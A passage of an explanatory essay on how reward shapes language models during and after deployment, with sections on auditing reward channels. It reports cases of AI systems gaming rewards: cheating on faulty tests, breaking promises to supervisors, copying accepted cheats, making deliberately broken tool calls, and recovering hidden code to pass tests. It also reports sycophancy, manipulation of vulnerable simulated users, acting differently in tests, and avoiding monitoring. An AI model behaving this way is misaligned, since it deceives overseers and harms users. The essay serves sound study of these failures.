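Learning also stops once every attempt earns the same reward. Jose and Stastny used a method that compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose two of eight attempts cheat and earn 1, and the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each cheating attempt gets a signal of +0.75 and each honest attempt gets −0.25. Once all eight cheat, the average is 1 and every signal is 0, like the signal in a rat that fully expects its pellet. In the models trained on the documents, misconduct stayed flat from this point to the end of training, even though cheating was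 still rewarded.

### Testing whether models seek reward

A model can cheat and misbehave without wanting the reward signal itself. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an early test of that possibility by Anthropic, studied how specification gaming could develop into something worse. It gradually led a version of Claude towards a chance to modify its own reward function. Turner says the model did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials, and he thinks this supports his view that models do not care about the signal. But that model was much less capable than today's, and overwriting the function is only one way to pursue reward. A model that picks its answers for their expected score would leave the function alone, and would usually behave just like a model that wants to do the task.

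Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these motives in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents about its grader, the automated process that scores its work. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted tasks completed. A model trying to do what its developers want should follow the leadership in both cases, while one trying to score well should follow the grader.

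Like outcome devaluation in rats, this test changes the learner's information about the consequences of an action, then measures its choices before any new reward can train it. If the new information changes the model's behaviour, the grader's approval is a goal in the sense used here, though possibly only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training and were saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

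| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The models also increasingly followed the grader on trivial programming choices, such as which kind of loop to use. When the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little during training. Reinforcement learning had therefore made the models more responsive to graders in particular, not just more obedient in general.

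Training a model to cheat had a similar effect, raising the average gap from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, reports a much smaller effect in another model, Kimi K2.5.

These results are the best evidence so far for Turner's critics, who expect varied training to strengthen a general habit of working out what will earn reward. The late version of o3 applied this habit to preferences it had learned only from documents. A collection of task-specific tricks would not adapt in this way.

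However, a model that broke its promise still completed the task, so these results do not meet Turner's standard for reward optimization. In one transcript that comes closer, a user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of text showed a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But the researchers chose that transcript by hand, so it does not show how common such choices are. The results also do not show how o3 behaved after safety training.

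### Copying a cheat with fixed weights

Models can also start cheating without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on released models whose weights never changed. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test and instructions not to cheat to pass it.

In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Results varied considerably between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

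The word "accepted" resembles a reward because it marks behaviour as successful. Here it influenced the agents as text they read, and it seems to have worked partly as permission. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But a rejected cheat still worked as a way to pass the test. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway.

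Vaid then gave agents a new problem and an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore ended with the conversation that contained the cheat. Later training a model on the accepted work could put the habit into its weights, but Vaid did not test this.

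### How often current models cheat

Current models range from cheating very rarely to cheating most of the time, according to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The tracker tested 20 models as agents in 25 scenarios. The table gives the average share of runs in which an agent cheated. The figures for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

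| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report this. An agent might do this because it fails to account for side effects, without trying to raise its score.

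A low cheating rate also doesn't reveal a model's motive. The late version of o3 usually kept its promise, but only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A model could likewise do well on Gray Swan's test because it cares about the task or because it expects cheating to be penalised. Asking the model is of limited use, because in experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

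### Where the comparison with synapses breaks down

In backpropagation, the change to each connection depends on whether that connection made the rewarded text more or less likely, which a Hebbian trace does not record. Suppose a unit in a language model represents the option of cheating, and its activity makes an honest answer less likely. If the unit is active but the model still answers honestly and earns a reward, a three-factor rule with a Hebbian trace strengthens the connections that activated the unit, while backpropagation weakens them.

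This limits how far the perfect-labels experiment supports the claim that reward strengthens whatever was active. The model had written out its thoughts about tests, and training made that text more likely. If the model had not written those thoughts down, training on the honest answer might have weakened them. The experiment supports the narrower claim that reward strengthens what a model does on the way to a good result, including the reasoning it writes down.

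Engineers can also choose which weights store a change. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, direct the updates from detected cheats into a separate set of weights, which they remove after training. In small models with simple monitors, this prevented cheating, including some that the monitors missed, while the models still learned the task. The method gates where updates are stored. Ordinary gradient training has no such gate, and a signal that reaches all marked synapses alike could not provide one.

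The delay before a reward matters much less in a language model than at a synapse. The training program stores the text and recalculates the model's activity once the score is known, so no trace has to last until then. The first sentence of an hour-long attempt can receive the same signal as the last. Each update also combines many attempts. Wong and colleagues used 256, with 16 at each of 16 problems. A coincidence in one attempt therefore has little effect unless it recurs in others, whereas a single visit to a new arena could preserve a rat's memory of an unrelated shock.

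A language model also starts reinforcement learning with concepts that a rat lacks. It has read about cheating, graders and permission, and about the kinds of character that go with them. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in preliminary work, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, that training on documents that discussed cheating without demonstrating it could raise or lower a model's rate of cheating. A model's existing associations help determine what else changes when it is rewarded, which may be why rewarded cheating spread to sabotage in some models and stayed within programming in others.

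Finally, training usually stops before people use the model. A rat eventually stops pressing a lever that no longer delivers pellets, but if a cheat stops working after a model's release, the failure doesn't change the weights, so the habit remains until the developer trains the model again, perhaps using feedback from its users. The experiments on trained models therefore measure the effects that remain after a limited period of reward. In an agent that kept learning, a change in the tests could again make some attempts succeed and others fail. The signals would then no longer be zero, and the agent's habits could start to change again.

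## Reward channels in deployed systems: failures, design and auditing

Some developers keep training a model while people use it. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, turns its users' reactions into rewards for its coding model, Composer, and can release a retrained version every five hours. What such a model learns depends on the whole reward channel, which is every step between an event and the learning update: measuring what happened, filtering the records, scoring them and delivering the score. A mistake at any step can teach the model something its developers did not intend.

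### A coding model that learns from its users

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains its Composer model on users' responses. Software in the editor records how people respond to Composer's work. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from use of the current version and converts the responses into rewards. A training program then uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor runs the new version, or checkpoint, through a set of tests and releases it if it shows no significant decline. Cursor keeps the cycle short because the method works best when the data come from the same model that is being trained.

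Cursor measured the benefit with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. With the retrained Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample size or margin of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable the two smaller gains are.

Training also went wrong twice. Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer then learned to deliberately make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for them. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting the invalid calls as failures.

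The other problem was that Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward came from Composer's edits, and it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Some of the questions were presumably useful, but the reward never made asking another question worse than making an edit, so the rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through its monitoring and changed the reward function.

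Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because people who want their work done will object, and each attempt serves as a bug report. This holds only if users notice the problem and their reaction reaches the training data. Cursor was discarding the examples with broken calls, so users' reactions to them could not reach the training data.

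### What a discarded failure teaches

Discarding an example isn't neutral, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that on some difficult task Composer makes a real attempt 90% of the time and emits a broken call otherwise. If the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and one attempt in five succeeds, the average reward for an attempt is −0.6.

In a softmax policy with two actions, the difference between the actions' scores, θ, sets the probability of an attempt:

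p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ))

A policy-gradient method without a baseline changes θ by the reward times the slope of the log-probability of the action the model took. That slope is 1 − p, or 0.1, for an attempt and −p, or −0.9, for a broken call. The expected change is each action's probability times its reward times its slope, summed over both actions.

| Action | Chance | Slope | Contribution if broken calls are discarded | Contribution if broken calls score −1 |
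|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt, average reward −0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.054 | −0.054 |
| Broken call | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0 | +0.090 |
| Expected push on attempting | | | −0.054 | +0.036 |

With the broken calls discarded, attempts become rarer even though no broken call ever earned anything. Once broken calls score −1, attempts become more common. The general formula is

expected push = p × (1 − p) × (average reward for attempting − reward for a broken call)

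where a discarded call counts as 0. The size of the penalty therefore matters. A score of −0.5 for a broken call would give 0.09 × (−0.1) = −0.009, and attempts would still decline, only more slowly.

Jackson and colleagues write as if Composer had figured out the trick. It may have, but the reward arithmetic would produce the same behavior in a model with no concept of reward.

Subtracting a baseline removes the bias from a signal's average only if the baseline suits the task. With a baseline of −0.6, attempts average zero and the push disappears. But a user's request may never come up again, so a developer may have to use an average over many requests. If that average were +0.2, attempts at this task would average −0.8, and the push towards broken calls would grow to −0.072.

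Cursor had earlier used the same arithmetic on purpose in Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain it with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is q, a suggestion earns 0.75q − 0.25(1 − q), or q − 0.25, on average. The model should therefore show nothing whenever q is below 25%. Cursor intended Tab to have this way to avoid a negative reward, whereas the filter in Composer created one by accident. The new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted a 28% larger share of them, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01).

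### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that caused the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The release finished on a Friday. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

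OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small shift in weighting can be enough to cause this. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 below a frank one, and users score it 0.5 above. If user feedback has 20% of the weight, the flattering answer's advantage is 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.06, so training discourages flattery. Raising that weight to 30% changes the advantage to +0.01, and training then encourages flattery. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its own.

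OpenAI's automated test results looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Such tests rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that had gone into the new reward, so the test was poorly suited to revealing a fault in that feedback.

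In its first, much shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It did not mention the weakened primary signal or its decision to overrule testers who had doubts. Willison (2025), a software developer, called that account "relatively thin" and later compared the second one to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Neither company published its reward function or the data behind its conclusions. Companies can also report only the failures that someone noticed, and they choose which of those to publish, so their reports cannot show how often reward channels fail. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets a reasonable standard for any claim about a deployed system, but few published cases meet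 it. The standard is to report what the learner controlled, how it reached production, which guardrails and fallbacks were in place, and how the developers measured its effects.

### Auditing the signal

The neuromodulatory model suggests examining four things in a reward channel: the signal, what was eligible for change when it arrived, the gate on learning, and what persisted afterwards.

An auditor would start checking the signal by looking at its average for each type of task, because a signal that looks balanced overall can push steadily in one direction on the hardest requests. There is good evidence for this check from the mathematics, from Frémaux and colleagues' simulations, and from the broken calls in Composer, a product in use.

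The auditor would then list every way an event can end up without a score and find out what number the software assigns instead. *Quality Over Clicks* (2026) describes an online shopping system that suggests queries to customers. If the service that computes the reward fails, the system retries up to three times and then assigns what the paper calls a neutral reward of 0. Without a baseline, a reward of 0 means the model learns nothing from that example, but 0 is still better than being scored wherever the average reward is negative. If the model could make the service fail, perhaps by writing something that takes too long to score, it could avoid negative rewards as Composer did.

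RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of Cursor's method that handles silence differently. It records a suggestion as rejected if the user does not accept it within ten seconds. If someone takes 12 seconds to read a long suggestion and then accepts it, the system still records a rejection. This rule could teach a model to prefer suggestions that people can judge quickly.

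*Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an unobserved reward its own symbol, ⊥, so that a program cannot process it as zero. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) illustrates the difference with a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent no longer sees any reward, but its task is the same because the supervisor would give the same rewards if present.

The other thing to check is the delay between an action and its feedback. Composer now gets most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so an edit that causes a fault a month later will already have been rewarded. Cursor expects feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but more informative, because users will judge finished work.

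This part of the audit is most likely to miss harm to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one setting, a chatbot acted as a therapist, and only 2% of users would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Those users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage the harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

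This would barely change an average over all users. If the harm reaches one conversation in 50, an auditor who reads 20 at random has a 67% chance of seeing none of it, and one who reads 100 still has a 13% chance. Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users to be exploitable, so the experiment does not measure how common such users are.

### What was eligible for change

A reward strengthens whatever led to the rewarded output, so an auditor needs a record of the context and reasoning present when the system produced it. The experiments on honest answers with suspicious reasoning and on permission to cheat support keeping this record, as does an odd case from OpenAI's products.

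OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. The company later traced the pattern to an optional "Nerdy" personality. Responses with that setting made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

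OpenAI then compared answers to the same training task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage a nerdy style scored answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. Like the lamp that lights up with every pellet, the words happened to be present when the style earned its reward, though nobody had meant to reward them.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt, but when OpenAI tracked mentions during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. A record of the context in which a reward applied can therefore show where a habit may have started, but not how far it will spread.

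OpenAI's comparison of paired answers is a practical method for this part of an audit, but someone must first suspect a particular feature. A slight tendency to agree with wealthy customers would be much harder to spot and count than goblins. Automated testing of thousands of features produces false alarms, about 500 for every 10,000 irrelevant features at the usual 5% threshold.

Written reasoning is also an imperfect guide. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models a private space to think and found that the reasoning mostly justified whatever the training had rewarded, although the training had not used written reasoning. An auditor who read it might mistake a justification for the cause of the model's behavior.

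### Who controls the gate

In a deployed system, the gate includes the learning rate, the filters that select data, and the people who decide which checkpoint to release. An experiment by Coddington and colleagues shows why the gate deserves separate attention. Mice given extra dopamine after licking licked less, apparently because the dopamine enlarged an update whose direction was set by something else.

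Selecting training data can greatly change how much each example counts. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would get a heart from users. They raised the share of messages with hearts from about 0.1% in the original traffic to 10% in the training data, which multiplied the weight of a message with a heart, relative to one without, by about 111. This was reasonable because a model can learn little when only one example in a thousand is positive. But it also gave the same extra influence to the kinds of people who give hearts and the moods in which they give them.

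*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes questions that suit this part of an audit, including how often the developers retrain each component and whether they reweight, filter or discard data. Asking the second question early enough could have exposed Composer's broken calls.

An auditor can easily miss what a filter removed, because the remaining data look clean. Keeping a sample of the rejected examples and counting them by type at each checkpoint solves this. A steady rise in invalid tool calls would have been a warning.

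Filters also change what the model learns to do. When Williams and colleagues used other language models to remove problematic conversations from the training data, harmful behaviour fell in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation. An agent may also control part of the gate. *Beyond Optimism* describes an agent that can press a button to switch monitoring on, but incurs a penalty for doing so. Its best policy is to go to the goal with monitoring off. The hidden reward still counts towards the agent's task in that example, so avoiding monitoring does no harm. But in a system that learns only from what it records, an agent that avoids monitoring would not be corrected for what it does unobserved.

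### What persisted

The last part of the audit examines the lasting effects of the rewards, and animal research supplies two tests for this. For a devaluation test, an auditor could tell a checkpoint of Composer that reviewers now count a broken tool call as a failure. If the checkpoint stopped making such calls before receiving any new reward, the calls had been a means to a better score. If it continued, they were closer to a habit. Højmark and colleagues' experiments with beliefs about graders are good evidence that this kind of test can work on language models.

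In a withdrawal test, the auditor would copy a checkpoint, remove one component of the reward, continue training and measure how quickly the behaviour faded. This needs more care than withdrawing a reward from a rat, because a model can stop learning altogether. If the removed component was the only reward and there is no baseline, the training signal is always zero and the weights never change, so the behaviour would last indefinitely. The auditor has to keep the other rewards in place so that the model can still learn to do something else.

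Running both tests on successive checkpoints would show whether a tendency was growing. OpenAI did part of this when it tracked mentions of goblins through training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Neither OpenAI nor Cursor describes a devaluation test on a model in use, so this part of the audit is untested on deployed systems that keep learning.

The main weakness of testing is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and acts differently in each. Standard tests may also measure the wrong thing. Williams and colleagues' manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training improved such scores without removing much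 of the harm.

A habit that has disappeared may also return if the association behind it survives, as it seemed to in Jeong and colleagues' mice. An auditor could look for a surviving association by briefly restoring the old reward and comparing how fast the system relearns the habit with how fast it first learned it.

### Several channels instead of one

The most obvious change to the design is to use more than one reward signal, so that each can limit the influence of the others. Dopamine and serotonin respond to reward in opposite ways, which suggests that brains do something similar.

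Han and colleagues tried this with three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. They trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on hearts, and gave each version at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
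| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages that said "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often, sometimes in reply to a greeting. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

The other two channels limited the damage but did not prevent it. One reason may be that each reward model scored its own set of prompts, so no model scored how helpful a farewell was on the prompts used for hearts. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, but did not test this.

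The more general objection is that combining several channels badly can be worse than using one good signal. OpenAI's update had many reward signals, and adding one more seems to have weakened the one that mattered. More channels also mean more small effects to measure. Even with a million prompts per version, the estimated 9.7% gain in hearts had an uncertainty range of about 0.7% to 18.7%. A developer who released a new version every few hours would seldom have enough data to detect a change of that size in such a rare signal.

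A reward channel can also carry more than a number. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that a single score for a very long task gives little information about any one mistake within it. If the model calls a tool that does not exist and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the error hardly affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. The hint changes the probabilities of the model's next words. For that turn only, training moves the probabilities the model produces without the hint towards those it produces with it.

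*Experience-Driven Online Learning for Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) similarly argues that, for systems that recommend products or media, learning through a reward is limited by what the reward can encode. It proposes extracting reusable lessons from users' responses and training them into the model.

Unlike a broadcast signal, both methods specify which part of the learner's behaviour to change. But a person or program has to write the hint or lesson, and a mistaken hint would teach a specific error more efficiently than a mistaken score would. Cursor says it used hints for matters ranging from coding style to communication, but it does not report how the model would have performed without them.

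### Learning only from ground truth

Another option is to update the model only when a reliable check can show whether it succeeded. This resembles Byrnes's idea of pausing some updates when there is no evidence for them. It would exclude heart reactions and most thumbs ratings from training.

Checks that look reliable can still be gamed. To train Composer 2.5, Cursor deleted features from working programs and asked the model to rebuild them, with each program's own tests as the reward. In one case the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code from it. In another it decompiled a program to reconstruct the code its solution was supposed to call. The tests passed, but they didn't measure the skill Cursor wanted to train. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring software.

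Skipping the update whenever ground truth is missing discards those examples, which is how Composer learned to make broken calls. If a model can influence whether its work gets checked, training will favour work that nobody can check on any task where checked work scores below zero on average. Scoring uncheckable work slightly below the average for similar checked work would remove that incentive, but it would also penalise honest work that happens to be hard to verify.

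The rule would also provide little training in tone, tact and honesty about uncertainty, since few automatic checks cover them. Using tests as a training signal is common, but neither Cursor nor OpenAI reports limiting a deployed model's learning to cases with ground truth. How well that would work is unknown.

### Slower consolidation, with a way back

A synapse can hold a change for about an hour before the brain keeps or discards it. A developer could similarly train a candidate version, watch how it behaves with a few users for days or weeks before making it the default, and keep earlier versions in reserve. OpenAI's reversal shows that a developer can return to an earlier version. Cursor's tests before each release apply the same idea over a shorter period.

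Fast releases leave little time to catch problems. OpenAI took about two days after its release to conclude something was wrong. At one release every five hours, nine more checkpoints could appear in that time, each trained on the behaviour of the one before. But Cursor has a reason to release quickly, because training on data from an older version makes learning less reliable and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

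A slow copy of the weights, like the one in NeuMoSync, would let the fast version keep learning. Suppose the copy moves 1% of the way towards the fast weights in each cycle. A fault that shifts the fast weights for ten cycles and then disappears leaves at most 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, of that shift in the copy. But a fault that lasts 500 cycles, a little over three months at Cursor's pace, leaves more than 99% of it. The copy would therefore filter out most of a brief fault but not a steady bias, and both of Composer's failures came from steady biases in the reward. NeuMoSync's slow copy helped with classifying images, but whether one would protect a language model from learning bad goals is untested.

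Restoring old weights may also fail to remove behaviour that the model has already passed on to later models. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality and removed the reward that favoured goblins, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and some of its training examples contained goblins. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the goblins.

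### Publishing the reward

Outsiders can check a reward channel only if they know what it contains. Gilbert and colleagues' Reward Reports would describe what a system optimizes, why its designers chose that, which outcomes they monitor without rewarding, and what events should prompt a review. A changelog would record each revision and the reason for it, because a system that keeps learning can change its behaviour until an earlier description no longer fits. They prepared an example report on BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot designed to improve through feedback. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) expresses the hope that such documents will eventually support formal certification, and that civil society groups will use them to identify effects on particular groups of people.

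A published reward is useful only if readers can find its faults. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) offers eight sanity checks. Five detect definite faults: rewards for behaviour instead of outcomes, rankings people would reject, an unacceptable tolerance for risk, loopholes a learner can find, and missing outcomes. The other three detect warning signs: counting the same outcome twice, tuning the reward by trial and error, and describing the problem incompletely.

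To test how reward functions rank outcomes, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway through its journey with a car that stays parked. Seven of nine published reward functions for self-driving cars gave the crash a higher score. They also calculated the crash rate at which driving and parking would score equally on average. For example, suppose a completed 10-kilometre trip scores 100, a crash halfway scores −100 and parking scores 0. Driving then breaks even when half of all trips end in a crash, which is one crash every 15 kilometres. For all nine functions, the break-even crash rate was at least as high as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States.

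The ranking check would have caught Composer's first failure before any training. A person would rank an honest attempt that fails above a deliberately broken call, but Cursor's rule gave a negative score to the attempt and not to the broken call. The same check works on a learned reward model. Nobody can read such a model like a formula, but an auditor can give it pairs of answers and compare the scores.

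Faults in a reward function are easier to find than to repair. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 experts to train an agent to avoid hunger in a simple grid, where it had to drink before it could eat. In 53% of cases the reward function failed to encode the task, so an agent that maximised it perfectly would have done something else. And 68% of the experts fitted their reward too closely to one learning algorithm or its settings. Many scored each situation by how good it seemed on its own, but the algorithm adds up rewards over time.

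Patching a reward after every failure, as Cursor does, carries the same risk. Knox and colleagues accept changes that make the reward a better measure of what people want. Counting broken calls as failures does this, but adjusting a reward until the rate of editing looks right might not.

Documentation also has weaknesses. The company that runs a system would write the report and could omit things from it, just as it could from a post-mortem. A document revised every few months cannot keep up with a model that changes several times a day. Gilbert and colleagues wrote the BlenderBot 3 report themselves, in correspondence with the chatbot's designers, and did not test whether such a report prevents failures.

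Publishing a detailed account of a company's reward might help its next model game that reward, since the account could end up in the model's training data. In Højmark and colleagues' experiments, the late version of o3 followed preferences that it had learned only from documents about its grader. Developers could exclude these reports from training or give the most sensitive parts only to auditors, though restricting access would leave everyone else relying on the company's word again.
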